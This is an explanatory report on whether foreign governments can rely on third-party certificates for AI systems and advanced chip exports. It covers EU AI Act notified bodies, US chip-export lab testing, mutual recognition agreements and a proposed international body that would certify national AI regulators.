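# Third-party certificates for AI models and chip shipments, and whether foreign governments can rely on them

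## What a certificate for an AI model or chip shipment claims

A third-party certificate is a written statement, by a body that is neither the seller nor the buyer, that a named item meets named requirements. Governments have long relied on such certificates for goods that their own officials cannot easily examine, such as medical devices and lifts. They are now extending the practice to the sale of AI models and products built on them, and to the export of the advanced chips used to train and run those models. The certifier is the body that examines the item and signs the certificate, and may be a laboratory, an inspection firm or an auditor. The relying authority is the government office that acts on a certificate it did not issue. Problems tend to arise when the two are in different countries, because the relying authority must decide whether to act on a certificate from a body that works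 under another country's law and over which it has no power.

### Two cases

A company outside the European Union that wanted to sell a face-recognition system to European stadium operators would be subject to the EU's AI Act. This 2024 law on artificial intelligence classes systems that identify people at a distance as high-risk, and their sellers must meet requirements on matters such as training data, technical documentation and cybersecurity. Those requirements were due to apply from August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved the date to 2 December 2027 for this kind of system because technical standards and national authorities were running late.

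A seller that has fully applied the official European standards may assess itself. If no such standards exist, or the seller has applied them only in part, a notified body does the check. This is a certifier designated by an EU member state. Under the European Commission's text of *Article 43* of the EU AI Act, the seller may choose any notified body, but a public authority takes over that role for police and immigration uses. Under the Commission's text of *Annex VII*, the notified body examines the company's quality management system and the product's technical documentation, then signs the certificate. The importer must keep a copy for ten years, according to the text of the Act on the law firm Mishcon de Reya's site.

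National regulators across the EU must accept the result. A regulator in Finland may act on the work of a certifier that Portugal designated, but the same law applies in both countries, and only the seller is foreign. The certificate also covers only the stadium system, not any general-purpose model it is built on. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) lists the duties of makers of such models as technical documentation, a copyright policy and a public summary of the training content, none of which is a third-party certificate.

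For a shipment of Nvidia H200 chips from California to a data centre in Shanghai, the exporting country sets the rule. In January 2026 the US Commerce Department's export-control office, the Bureau of Industry and Security, issued its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). Before that, applications to ship such chips to China met a presumption of denial. Under the new policy, officials weigh applications case by case for chips that score below 21,000 on "total processing performance", a US measure of how much arithmetic a chip can do, and that move less than 6,500 gigabytes per second to and from memory.

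One condition is that an independent laboratory in the United States checks every shipment before it leaves. The laboratory confirms that the chips' processing performance, memory bandwidth, interconnect bandwidth and built-in memory do not exceed the figures in the licence application. It may test a sample that it chooses itself. It certifies the result to the exporter, who submits the certificate to the bureau. The certificate is meant to satisfy the bureau, and no Chinese office reviews it.

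The laboratory does not check for diversion, the movement of a chip to a place, user or use that its licence does not allow. For that, the bureau relies mostly on the exporter's statements. The exporter states that the chips are not for military use, passes on the buyer's account of how it screens its own customers, and describes the building's security. The bureau may check these statements by any method it chooses.

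The stadium certificate attests to compliance with the importing government's rule, and the chip certificate to compliance with the exporting government's. In both cases, the government that wrote the rule also relies on the result. A certificate that a foreign government could rely on would go a step further.

### Who examines, and how

Certifiers already have a common vocabulary for this work in *Conformity assessment* (2020), the standard known as ISO/IEC 17000. Its publishers, the International Organization for Standardization and the International Electrotechnical Commission, produce many of the technical standards used in world trade. The standard defines conformity assessment as demonstrating that an item fulfils specified requirements, though an assessment can also find that it does not.

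ISO and IEC classify assessments by who performs them. In a first-party assessment, the provider or a consultant it hires and controls examines the provider's own item. A second-party assessment comes from someone with a user's interest in the item, such as a buyer or a regulator who enforces product law on the public's behalf. A government institute that tests a foreign model before ministries adopt it is therefore performing a second-party assessment. A third-party assessment comes from someone who is independent of the provider and has no user's interest in the item.

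The line between second-party and third-party assessment can blur. If the maker of the stadium system built it on its own general-purpose model, the Commission's AI Office becomes responsible for the assessment. The office entrusts the work to a notified body, which acts on the Commission's behalf but collects its fee directly from the seller. The Commission can withdraw the task at once if the body does it badly. ISO/IEC treat an outside firm as second-party when it acts for, and under the control of, someone with a user's interest, and it is arguable whether the Commission has that control here. This matters to a reader in Tokyo or Brasília because a notified body might be free of the seller's influence and still favour the Commission.

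Testing, inspection and auditing produce different results. Testing determines one or more characteristics of an item by a set procedure, and the output may be only a number. A laboratory that runs an H200 and records its memory bandwidth is testing. An inspector examines an item and determines whether it conforms to requirements, using professional judgement where those requirements are general. Someone who opens the crates and compares the contents with the licence is inspecting. An auditor gathers information and evaluates how far it shows that an item or organisation meets predefined requirements, as the notified body does when it examines the stadium company's quality management.

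In certification, which follows these steps, a third party issues a statement once someone has reviewed the findings and decided that they demonstrate conformity. A laboratory report with excellent results is not yet a certificate, because nobody has compared the results with a requirement. ISO/IEC also reserve the word "certification" for third parties and call a provider's statement about its own item a declaration. By that definition, what the US bureau calls the exporter's "certification" about military use is a declaration. Both kinds of statement are in the same licence file, and a reader who takes both for independent findings will overestimate what anyone has checked.

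Verification confirms that a claim about past events or existing results is true, while validation confirms that a claim about an intended future use is plausible. An examiner can verify that a chip had a certain bandwidth on the day of the test. On the day of shipment, however, the examiner can only validate the claim that the chip will stay in its Shanghai data centre for the next four years.

The word "attestation" can cause confusion because two professions use it differently. For ISO/IEC, it means issuing a statement, following a decision, that someone has demonstrated conformity. Certification is attestation by a third party. Chip engineers use the word more narrowly for remote attestation, in which a chip sends a signed message about which hardware and software are running. Typically, the manufacturer has placed a secret key inside the chip at the factory. The chip uses the key to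 sign a digest of its software, and a distant party can check the signature against the manufacturer's public records. The message describes the machine's state, but somebody still has to decide whether that state meets a requirement. Trusting the message also requires trusting the manufacturer, which in ISO/IEC's terms is a first party.

### The chain of trust

Five links connect a government's wish to a foreign official's decision to act on a certificate: the requirement, the test method, the certifier, the accreditation body and the relying authority.

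Somebody has to state the requirement. This is nearly trivial for chips, since the bureau wrote down the quantities, but it is harder for AI models. *Artificial Intelligence Certification* (2024), the report of a working group that Toronto's Schwartz Reisman Institute ran with the Responsible AI Institute and the World Economic Forum, found that early AI management standards either leave the meaning of "responsible" development open or define it in a way that may not match what governments want. The group concluded that governments must set the objectives, because otherwise certifiers do not know what to look for and buyers cannot compare certificates.

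A requirement then needs a test method that gives the same result whoever runs it. Kuch and Kirmes argue in *AI Certification* that the procedures for certifying AI are largely in place but the test methods are missing. Specialists have not agreed on how to measure bias in a dataset, how much bias is acceptable, or what threshold a model must pass to count as robust. Kuch and Kirmes both work for Germany's national accreditation body, so they have every reason to think the existing system fit for AI, which lends some weight to their list of what it lacks. They also distinguish the tests a developer runs while building a system from the tests a certifier needs, which specialists must validate, align internationally and make applicable to many different systems. A foreign regulator may therefore have no use for a developer's in-house score, even if the score is sound engineering.

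The certifier has to be competent and impartial. ISO/IEC distinguish impartiality, meaning objectivity about the outcome, from independence, meaning freedom from another party's control. An independent laboratory can still lack impartiality, for instance if it hopes to win the next contract. The US bureau addresses part of this problem by barring laboratories with a financial stake in any party to the transaction, though laboratories may still charge for testing.

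An accreditation body formally confirms that a certifier is competent, impartial and consistent in a particular kind of work. Its authority may come from a government, contracts or market acceptance. In Europe it comes from governments. Accreditation bodies in an agreement group can also send representatives to assess a fellow member, a process ISO/IEC call peer assessment. The bureau's chip rule does not include an accreditation body. The bureau set the criteria for laboratories itself, and it may disqualify any laboratory at any time and for any reason.

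The last link is the authority that relies on the certificate. Kuch and Kirmes write that accreditation is meant to make one country's results recognisable in other World Trade Organization members as equivalent to those of their own certifiers. Accreditation gives a foreign authority grounds to accept a certificate but does not oblige it to.

A certificate is reliable only if every one of these links holds. A flawless test against the wrong requirement is useless to the reader, and so is a well-chosen requirement applied by a certifier who passes everything. Suppose, for illustration, that a foreign official gives each of the first four links a 90% chance of holding, and that failures are independent. The chance that all four hold is 0.9⁴, or about 66%. A perfect certifier would raise it only to about 73%. Real failures tend to occur together, since a lax accreditation body lets in lax certifiers.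 If the odds for each link stayed the same, this clustering would raise the chance that all four hold somewhat, but never above the odds of the weakest link.

A home government can tolerate weak links in certification more easily than a foreign one because it can fix them. The US bureau can rewrite the requirement or drop a laboratory by letter, and the Commission can quickly take a task away from a notified body. An official in Singapore, where a shipment of H200s might change planes, can do none of this. That official would learn from the laboratory's certificate that the chips, or a sample of them, performed no better than the exporter had told Washington, but not whether the shipment complied with Singapore's law or who would end up using the chips.

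### What a certificate can cover

A certificate may cover an item, such as a batch of chips or one version of a model, or it may cover a company's management system, the procedures by which the company runs its work. For AI developers the relevant standard is ISO/IEC 42001, and a company that holds this certificate has shown that it can set up and run such a system. Kuch and Kirmes call management-system certificates "the only trust anchor available" for complex models whose behaviour is hard to predict, because certifiers can examine the developer's controls but cannot yet measure the model. Such a certificate does not tell an official whether a particular model will help someone write malware, only that the company has a procedure for dealing with such questions.

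A certificate may also cover a whole country. One government, or an international body, concludes that another country's controls are sound and then eases the checks on individual goods. ISO/IEC's examples of what can be assessed include materials, persons and organisations but not countries, though governments often judge whole countries. These judgements can also be negative. Under the chip rule, officials start from a presumption of denial for most applications to ship to countries in Country Group D:5, a US list that includes China.

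Whatever the certificate covers, a foreign reader can put the same five questions to it.

1. Which rule does it cover? Conformity with an EU requirement is not conformity with an American or Japanese one, even where the wording looks alike.
2. Which item does it cover? For chips this might mean the sample or the whole pallet. For a model it might mean the version that the certifier examined or whatever the company is running after its next update.
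3. On what evidence does it rest? The certifier may have measured the item, watched it at work or read the seller's documents.
4. For how long does it hold? ISO/IEC provide for surveillance, meaning repeat assessments that keep a certificate valid, and for suspension and withdrawal by the certifier. A relying authority abroad needs some way of hearing about a withdrawal.
5. Who pays if it is wrong? ISO/IEC note that the assurance in a certificate does not in itself amount to a contractual or legal guarantee. Any compensation has to come from a contract or a statute, and from a court that the injured party can reach.

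## The case for extending mutual recognition of product certificates to AI

Governments have long used mutual recognition agreements to rely on foreign certifiers they cannot supervise. Under such a treaty, each of two governments keeps its own product rules and lets certifiers designated by the other test goods against them. If an agreement covered AI, a laboratory in Osaka could test a Japanese face-recognition system against the EU's requirements, and a regulator in Madrid would treat its certificate like one from Munich. The laboratory would answer to the Japanese government, even though it certified compliance with EU rules.

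People who want mutual recognition agreements for AI usually point first to the number of different rules. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (Faveri, Shank and colleagues, 2025) describes companies that do not know which AI rules and standards to follow, or which firms to hire to check their compliance. It argues for deliberate overlap between countries' rules to make trade easier, let new firms enter markets and stop multinationals from shopping around for a lenient regulator. Heidi Lund, who chairs a working party on product regulation at the United Nations Economic Commission for Europe, warned in a launch notice from the commission that fragmented AI rules, together with security and geopolitical tensions, risk "creating new barriers to trade".

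Countries can recognize each other's certificates without having similar rules. Even if Japan and the EU disagreed about whether shops may use AI to read customers' emotions, a Japanese laboratory could still determine whether a product meets the European rule. The two governments would only have to agree that the laboratory is competent. A company selling in ten markets would still have to meet ten sets of rules, but it could use a certifier at home instead of waiting for one in each foreign market.

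Queues for certification may be long. Taylor (2025), in *Euro Roundup*, reported that Team-NB, the association of European medical device certifiers, had warned that a shortage of organisations able to review AI devices could hinder the AI Act. A treaty that admitted Japanese or Canadian laboratories would increase the number of reviewers, if those countries have AI examiners to spare.

### How an agreement works

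A mutual recognition agreement usually has a general text and an annex for each product sector. Each annex names the laws it covers on both sides, and the agreement does not apply to certificates issued under other laws. If the EU and Japan added an annex for AI, it would list the relevant AI laws on each side.

First, Japan's government would designate laboratories and auditors that know the EU's AI requirements. It would check their competence, often with an accreditation body's help, and send the list to Brussels. The EU would do the same for its own certifiers and Japanese law. Each side would thereby let the other decide who is competent to apply its rules.

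The next stage is a fixed period of confidence-building, often a year or more. Officials exchange test reports and sit in on each other's audits, and laboratories on both sides may test the same product to see whether their results agree. Some sectors have never got past this stage.

After that, the importing side must accept a listed certifier's result as it would a domestic one, without repeating the test. It can still act against the product. If the Japanese system misidentified people in Madrid, Spanish regulators could order it off the market regardless of who had certified it.

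Either side may challenge a certifier on the other's list. The challenger normally has to give its reasons in writing, and a joint committee of officials from both sides then considers the dispute and may have the certifier inspected. The committee decides by consensus, so neither government can remove the other's certifier on its own.

The contested certifier is typically suspended from issuing certificates under the treaty until the committee settles the matter, while its earlier certificates usually remain valid unless there is a safety reason to withdraw them. A government that has lost confidence in the arrangement can give notice and leave. These powers are slower to use than those of the US Bureau of Industry and Security, which can drop a chip-testing laboratory by letter.

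Mutual recognition could in principle also apply to the bureau's check on chip exports, with the roles reversed. The bureau now requires the laboratory to be in the United States. Under an agreement, it might accept one in Taiwan, where contract manufacturers make the chips. The certificate would still show an American authority that the chips comply with an American rule, so the country receiving them would have no more to rely on than before.

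### Equivalent rules and accreditation networks

Two other arrangements often go by the name of mutual recognition, although they ask a government to trust different things.

| Arrangement | Rules the certifier applies | Who vouches for the certifier | Must the importing government accept the result? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mutual recognition agreement | The importing country's | The exporting government | Yes, for laws in the annexes |
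| Recognition of equivalent rules | The exporting country's | The exporting government | Yes, once it has declared the rules equivalent |
| Accreditation network | Any standard within the network's scope | An accreditation body that its peers have evaluated | No, unless its own law says so |

A government that recognises another country's rules as equivalent admits goods made to them because they achieve the same aim as its own. It has to compare the two laws, including how much risk each tolerates. The European Union has begun such a comparison within its own law. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, the July 2026 amendment to the AI Act, requires the Commission to identify by August 2027 where existing product-safety law already protects people as well as the Act does, so that it can limit the Act's duties there. The comparison would be harder with a foreign AI law, since the EU controls neither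 its text nor its enforcement.

Accreditation bodies, which vouch for certifiers, belong to international networks whose members evaluate one another and undertake to treat each other's accreditations as equivalent. For decades there were two worldwide networks: the International Laboratory Accreditation Cooperation (ILAC), for accreditors of laboratories and inspection firms, and the International Accreditation Forum (IAF), for accreditors of firms that certify products, people and management systems. They agreed to merge into Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated, with a planned start in January 2026. A single network suits AI, where a certificate may need both a test and an audit. The merger does not change the legal position, because members make their promises to one another and a ministry that never signed may ignore them.

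### What trade law asks of governments

Under Article 6 of the Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade, members of the World Trade Organization must already accept the results of other members' conformity assessment "whenever possible", even where the procedures differ from their own, as long as they are satisfied that those procedures give equivalent assurance. They may first ask for consultations about the foreign certifier's competence, and they must treat proven compliance with international guides, for instance through accreditation, as a sign of competence. The agreement also encourages them to negotiate mutual recognition agreements when another member asks.

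Because of the word "satisfied", an importing government that can explain its doubts about a foreign AI laboratory has a fair defence. The agreement also allows technical rules for national security, among other aims. And it covers goods, while much AI reaches users through online services such as chatbots, so it is arguable how far these duties extend to them.

The United Nations' *Compliance of products with embedded artificial intelligence* (2024) addresses AI more directly. It contains a voluntary framework for regulating products with embedded AI and a declaration that government agencies can sign to adopt it. The framework suggests that suppliers declare the compliance of limited-risk products themselves and that independent bodies assess high-risk ones. An agency that adopts it signals that it accepts third-party assessment of a product's AI features, within or outside existing mutual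 recognition agreements. Signatories also pledge to propose sample cases that might later become a basis for mutual recognition.

UNECE describes the method as flexible and non-binding, so an agency could sign the declaration and still reject every foreign certificate. The method's practical value is in its shared vocabulary and, if agencies write them, its sample cases.

### What the EU's AI Act offers foreign certifiers

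The EU has gone further than the United Nations text by giving foreign certifiers a legal role. That role is small because few AI systems need a third-party certificate.

The Act treats two groups of systems as high-risk. Annex III lists sensitive uses such as recruitment, credit scoring, education and border control. Sellers assess most of these systems themselves, and the only ones that may need a notified body are biometric systems that identify people at a distance, sort them by physical traits or infer their emotions. Annex I covers AI inside products that EU safety law already regulates, such as medical devices, toys and lifts. The AI check is part of the product's ordinary assessment, which involves a notified body if the product law requires one.

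Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 kept this division but changed its timing and some of its boundaries. It postponed the rules for all Annex III systems, including the stadium system, to 2 December 2027, while the rules for AI in regulated products start on 2 August 2028. Legal 500 points out that these dates apply whether or not technical standards are ready. Legislators also moved machinery out of the AI Act's main regime and told the Commission to write matching AI requirements into machinery law, so a treaty annex that named only the AI Act would miss most factory robots.

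Certifiers that already assess medical devices or lifts may now examine the AI inside them if an authority has checked their independence and competence. They must apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028, about six months before the product rules take effect. Manufacturers allowed to assess their own products under product law keep that option only if they have applied official standards or Commission specifications that cover all the Act's technical requirements.

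If a seller has lawfully placed one unit of a given type and model on the market before the relevant date, it may keep selling that model without a certificate until it significantly changes the design. For systems meant for public authorities, this exemption ends in August 2030. An official in Tokyo should therefore expect to see European AI products that are legal in Europe but have no certificate, and should not assume that they failed a test.

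Article 39, in the text at ai-act-law.eu, allows a certifier established under a third country's law to be authorised to do a notified body's work if the EU has concluded an agreement with that country and the certifier either meets the requirements of Article 31 or ensures "an equivalent level of compliance". Article 31 contains the rules on independence, staff and competence, but it also requires a notified body to have its legal seat in a member state. No foreign certifier could meet that condition, which is presumably why Article 39 includes the equivalence clause.

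Recital 127 of the EU AI Act cites the EU's WTO commitments in urging the Commission to "pursue the conclusion of mutual recognition agreements with third countries". Recitals guide interpretation but create no duty that a foreign government could enforce. The 2026 amendment left Article 39 unchanged.

No mutual recognition agreement appears to cover AI yet. The EU has such agreements with Australia, Japan, Switzerland and the United States, among others, but they predate the AI Act and cover only the laws listed in their annexes. Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein may end up applying the Act itself, which is a much deeper commitment than recognising certificates. According to the Future of Life Institute, the Act was still under scrutiny in June 2026 for incorporation into the agreement that ties those countries to the EU's single market. Until a treaty exists, a foreign laboratory can contribute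 only as a subcontractor to a notified body, which signs the certificate and takes full responsibility for the work.

Even with a mutual recognition agreement, it is unclear whether a laboratory in Osaka could act on the Commission's behalf, as a notified body does when it examines a system built on the seller's own general-purpose model.

### How much of the system exists

An agreement would also need European certifiers and standards for the foreign ones to match. Under the European Commission's *Article 35*, the Commission must number each notified body and keep a public list. The number of bodies that have qualified for AI is uncertain but probably small. In March 2026 DEKRA (2026), a German testing company, announced that the Dutch Accreditation Council had made it the first accredited certifier for biometric AI under the Act. DEKRA presented this as authority to assess such systems,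 but accreditation alone does not confer that authority. According to the Bundesnetzagentur's *Notification*, a guide from the German regulator, a national authority must also verify and designate the certifier and officially notify the Commission and the other member states before the certifier may carry out assessments under the Act.

There was one harmonised standard for the Act, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated in October 2026. A harmonised standard is a European standard whose reference the Commission has published in the EU's Official Journal. The European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, had missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and the other standards were still in development. The finished standard, EN 18286, sets requirements for the quality management system of any organisation that provides AI systems, according to CEN-CENELEC's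 *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026). It took legal effect on 14 October 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*.

A company that follows a harmonised standard gets a presumption of conformity. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that public authorities must then prove that the product breaks the law. Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026) notes that for EN 18286 the presumption covers only Article 17, the Act's article on quality management. There is no official standard yet for the accuracy of the stadium system's software or the quality of its training data. If the rules applied today, the seller could not use self-assessment and would need a notified body.

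### When the certified system changes

A certificate from Osaka would also have to remain valid after the next software update. Under Article 43 of the AI Act, a system needs a new assessment after a substantial modification, which is a change that the seller did not plan for in the original assessment and that either affects compliance or alters the system's intended purpose. The system may keep learning without a new assessment if the seller described the changes in advance and the notified body examined them as part of the technical documentation.

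Suppose the stadium company retrains its software every month on new camera images. If it has declared that it will do so, with limits on how far error rates may move, the certificate covers the monthly updates. If it adds a feature that guesses spectators' moods, it needs a fresh assessment. For changes in between, the seller must report any that could affect compliance to the notified body that issued the certificate, which decides whether to approve them or require a new assessment.

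The certifier's relationship with the seller therefore continues after the certificate is issued. Under a treaty, the importing country would depend on the Osaka laboratory for the original verdict and for later decisions about which changes matter. There could be many of these decisions, since certificates for Annex III systems last up to four years. The confidence-building stage would have to cover them as well as the tests, for example by giving both sides' certifiers the same list of updates and comparing which ones they send back.

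A customer can also trigger the duty by substantially modifying a high-risk system, because it then legally becomes the system's provider and takes on the assessment. Under the 2026 amendment, the original maker must then supply documentation, known failure modes and technical access, unless it had clearly specified that its system was not to be turned into a high-risk one. If the maker of a foreign system used that exception, an importer who adapts the system may have little for the certifier to examine.

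### General-purpose models and management systems

The European Commission supervises makers of general-purpose AI models, and they do not need a certifier. Their duties under the EU AI Act have applied since August 2025, and Legal 500 notes that the Commission has been able to fine them since 2 August 2026. Since that date, the Commission has also been able to demand access to frontier models, which are general-purpose models among the most capable of their time. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Commission's evaluation unit has 36 staff.

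The Commission has not asked for harmonised standards for these models either. It points companies to a voluntary code of practice, which European Parliament Research notes cannot give them a presumption of conformity. The process may produce a file in Brussels or a fine, but it does not produce a certificate, so Japan would have nothing to recognise for a frontier model under a mutual recognition agreement on the AI Act.

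Developers can offer an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate for their management system instead of a product certificate. To earn one, a company sets an AI policy, assesses the risks and effects of its systems, chooses controls for them, and then audits and reviews its own performance. ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, adds AI-specific requirements for certifiers to the general rules for firms that audit management systems, including what their auditors must know. Through the accreditation networks, an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate can be accepted in more countries than any current product certificate for AI.

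A government that recognizes a foreign certificate is accepting a finding about the company. Neither standard contains a test that a model must pass. The company decides which parts of its business the certificate covers and sets its own criteria for acceptable risk, within the standard's requirements. Two developers could hold the same certificate even if one refuses to release a model that gives useful help with malware and the other accepts that risk after a documented discussion. Auditors usually return once a year, and a developer may replace its main model several times between visits.

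An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate does not settle compliance with European law either. *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*, by adamleonsmith, reports that the AI Office considered in May 2024 that ISO/IEC 42001 did not fully match the AI Act, and that the EU left it out of the standards that support the law. EN 18286 fits the Act better, but it also concerns how a company is run.

### Can recognition come before standards?

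The most serious objection to the trade view is that recognition requires settled standards. Regulators in Madrid can rely on a lift cable test done in Osaka because a competent laboratory in either city would get the same result. AI testing is not yet that consistent. When TÜV SÜD, a German certifier, announced a partnership with the testing company QuantPi, it wrote that there are few established procedures for making AI test results usable in conformity assessment. TÜV SÜD was promoting a product meant to fill that gap, but its account agrees with the list of missing test methods that Kuch and Kirmes compiled while working at Germany's accreditation body.

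Competent laboratories could differ in how thoroughly they test. As an invented example, suppose the law requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy without giving a number. The Osaka laboratory shows the stadium system the faces of 1,000 people who are not on the watchlist and gets no false alarms. When n independent trials produce no failures, statisticians can be 95% confident that the true failure rate is below roughly 3/n. Here that is 0.3%, or up to 150 false alarms in a crowd of 50,000. A laboratory in Munich tests 30,000 faces and also gets no false alarms, which lowers the limit to 0.01%, or five false alarms in the same crowd. Both laboratories can truthfully certify that they found no errors. Confidence-building would reveal the difference between their tests but would not settle which test the law requires.

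The United Nations text that promotes recognition also concedes that no standard can describe an AI system's functions well enough for compliance to prove the product safe, that certifiers cannot look inside such systems, and that a system may behave differently under similar conditions. It proposes testing by scenario instead. Assessors list the hazards, work out the situations in which each could arise, estimate how severe and how frequent the harm would be, test the most probable and most dangerous cases, and judge the risk that remains. Two governments could agree on such a procedure without a finished standard, but the importing country would still have to specify how much remaining risk it tolerates.

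Defenders of mutual recognition reply that if missing standards were a reason to reject foreign certificates, they would also be a reason to reject certificates within the EU's own market. The AI Act requires a notified body to assess biometric systems when official standards are missing or the seller has not fully applied them, and a Finnish regulator must accept the judgement of a certifier that Portugal designated. Defenders argue that the EU therefore cannot cite missing standards as a reason to reject a certifier in Osaka.

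The reply is good, but supervision then becomes the difficulty. The Commission can investigate a Portuguese notified body and, if Portugal does nothing, suspend or withdraw its designation. Notified bodies must take part in a common coordination group, and a single European court makes the final ruling on what "appropriate" means. A treaty could give the Osaka laboratory a seat in the group and place its work before a joint committee, but it could not easily put the laboratory under that court's jurisdiction.

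Mutual recognition requires the importing country to have written down its own test, but it does not require an international standard or even similar laws. A foreign laboratory needs only skill to apply a published method. If it must interpret a word like "appropriate", it exercises discretion over another country's law, and governments seldom give that discretion to a body outside their authority. Error rates in face recognition are a promising place to start, because laboratories can measure them and the EU could publish the sample sizes and thresholds it wants. Negotiators could begin confidence-building with trial tests before December 2027, but a foreign certifier would have little to apply under an AI annex until CEN and CENELEC finish their standards on accuracy and data.

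## The case for certifying countries instead of products

Mutual recognition cannot help with frontier models while the AI Act provides no certificate for them. A government could instead ask whether a developer's home country supervises it properly. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposed an International AI Organization to check this by certifying jurisdictions rather than firms or models.

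The certificate would show compliance with international minimum rules that no single government had written. An importing country's regulators would rely on it to decide which AI products to let in, and an exporting country's licensing office would use it to decide where advanced chips may go. The plan covers civilian AI, meaning everything except systems a state builds for sensitive purposes such as military or intelligence work, and it concentrates on frontier models.

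### How a country would earn its certificate

The organisation would write its standards together with national regulators and companies, since a few firms hold most of the technical knowledge. Trager and colleagues leave open whether it would be a United Nations agency, an independent non-profit body or a partnership between governments and private groups. They suggest giving the countries most advanced in AI a larger say on its board, much as the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) reserves seats for the leaders in nuclear technology.

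Assessors would examine whether a country had written the standards into law and whether its regulators could reliably enforce them. The paper sketches three licences that the law might require. Developers would need one to train or release a model whose training takes more than, say, 10²⁴ arithmetic operations. Companies that train large models would need a second, which would depend on their security and compliance record. Operators of data centres with more than about 1,000 high-end chips would need the third. They could not sell computing power to unlicensed developers and would have to report customers who train frontier models.

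If Japan applied, assessors might check that it requires developers to describe their data, training method and hardware to the regulator before training starts, that it requires the developer or an outside tester to evaluate the model's risks, and that its officials can confirm which machines did the training. The assessors would not need to enter the developer's offices. Trager and colleagues want national regulators to deal with firms so that rival states cannot use an international inspectorate to collect technical secrets, as some states are thought to have done through the IAEA. Two of the paper's twelve authors worked at Microsoft, which has an interest in keeping foreign inspectors out, but governments also worry about losing secrets to them.

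Secrecy also makes the standards harder to set. If a developer finds a way to train equally capable models with a tenth of the computing power, a threshold of 10²⁴ operations will miss models it should catch. The developer's government may not want to explain why the threshold has to fall to 10²³. The organisation could restrict such information to a few staff under confidentiality agreements, as the IAEA does with intelligence reports, or consider a threshold that a government recommends without giving its reasons. Trager and colleagues expect these procedures to reduce the problem but probably not solve it.

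Countries without capable regulators could ask the organisation to monitor their companies, while keeping the power to impose penalties. This would let poorer countries join cheaply. But the organisation would then be judging those countries' oversight partly on its own work, and foreign governments would want somebody else to check its judgement because of that conflict of interest.

### Bans that apply by default

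Certification has force only if governments treat uncertified countries differently. Trager and colleagues propose that participating states admit AI products only if their supply chains run entirely through certified countries. These states could also refuse to export chips, models and other AI inputs to uncertified countries. A country would need a certificate to receive chips from them, but they could probably still refuse a certified country for other reasons, as governments can under existing chip export rules.

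In the stronger version of the plan, a country must pass these bans into its own law to be certified. Trager, Kreps and Harack suggest in *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI* that a few major players could start on these terms and that their trade policies would then draw others in.

The proposal is meant to make punishment the default when a member breaks a treaty's rules. Normally, the other members have to decide to punish the offender. Each loses trade by doing so and would rather leave it to the others, so often nobody acts. Under the proposal, the ban is already in every member's law, so a member that wanted to spare the offender would have to change its law and put its own certificate at risk.

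Suppose ten countries each divide their AI trade equally among the other nine, and one loses its certificate. Each remaining member gives up a ninth of its AI trade by enforcing the ban but risks the other eight-ninths by refusing, so enforcing it is clearly cheaper. If the offender instead accounts for 60% of every other member's AI trade, a member would lose 60% by enforcing the ban and at most 40% by refusing, and members that refused together might lose nothing.

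Trager and colleagues acknowledge this weakness, writing that the departure of a few key markets might set off a cascade that reduces the agreement to a weaker version without compulsory bans, if it survived at all. The stronger version would also take more political will to launch. In its favour they cite *International Treaties Have Mostly Failed to Produce Their Intended Effects*, a 2022 study by Steven Hoffman and colleagues, which found that treaties with enforcement provisions linked to trade or finance were the most likely to achieve their aims.

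### Aviation, shipping and money laundering

The proposal borrows from three international bodies that review governments.

| Body | What it reviews | What can follow a bad result |
|---|---|---|
| International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) | How well a country oversees its airlines, airports and aircraft | Other countries may keep its airlines out |
| International Maritime Organization (IMO) | Whether a country complies with international shipping standards | Foreign ports may delay, detain or refuse its ships |
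| Financial Action Task Force (FATF) | Whether controls on money laundering and terrorist financing exist in law and work in practice | FATF may put the country on a public "grey" or "black" list |

None of these bodies can close a border. ICAO publishes its findings, and national authorities decide how to respond. The US Federal Aviation Administration itself assesses foreign regulators against ICAO's standards and can bar the airlines of a country that falls short. China accepts foreign crew licences only if the requirements for getting them at least match ICAO's minimum.

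ICAO's audits have led countries to fix safety problems. After a 2016 audit raised a significant safety concern in Kyrgyzstan, experts from Georgia, Turkey, Ukraine and the United States trained its officials on site, and the country resolved the concern. Trager and colleagues also note that civil aviation accidents fell from 41 in 1944 to 23 in 2019 while passenger numbers rose many thousandfold. The audits explain little of that decline, since ICAO made them mandatory only in 1999 and aircraft had improved enormously by then. The audits can also miss a regulator's mistakes. The US Federal Aviation Administration approved the Boeing 737 MAX in 2017 with a flaw in its flight-control software, and 346 people died in two crashes in 2018 and 2019. The United States was in good standing with ICAO throughout.

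Shipping offers the best precedent for bans that apply by default. MARPOL, the IMO's main pollution treaty, requires its members to apply its rules to foreign ships in their ports, even ships from countries that never joined, so staying out brings no advantage. But in recent years the owners of hundreds of ships, many of them tankers carrying sanctioned oil, have escaped the rules by sailing under false flags. They claim to be registered in a country that has no record of their ships, so an audit of that country would not find them.

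Many countries have changed their laws to meet FATF's standards. According to Trager and colleagues, 76% of countries complied with its 40 recommendations in 2022, up from 36% in 2012, but nobody can easily measure whether money laundering has fallen. Between 2007 and 2015, roughly €200 billion, much of it suspicious, passed through the Estonian branch of Danske Bank, Denmark's largest lender, while neither Denmark nor Estonia was on a FATF list.

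### What a verdict on the regulator leaves out

A competent regulator can approve a dangerous product, as the FAA did with the Boeing 737 MAX. The same could happen with AI, and a foreign official could not identify the dangerous product from a certificate for the regulator.

Reviewers would also have few cases to judge from, whereas aviation regulators learn from millions of flights a year. Suppose the reviewers looked back at 20 frontier models that Japan had licensed and found no serious failure. By the 3/n rule from the face-recognition example, they could be 95% confident only that fewer than 15% of Japan's approvals go wrong.

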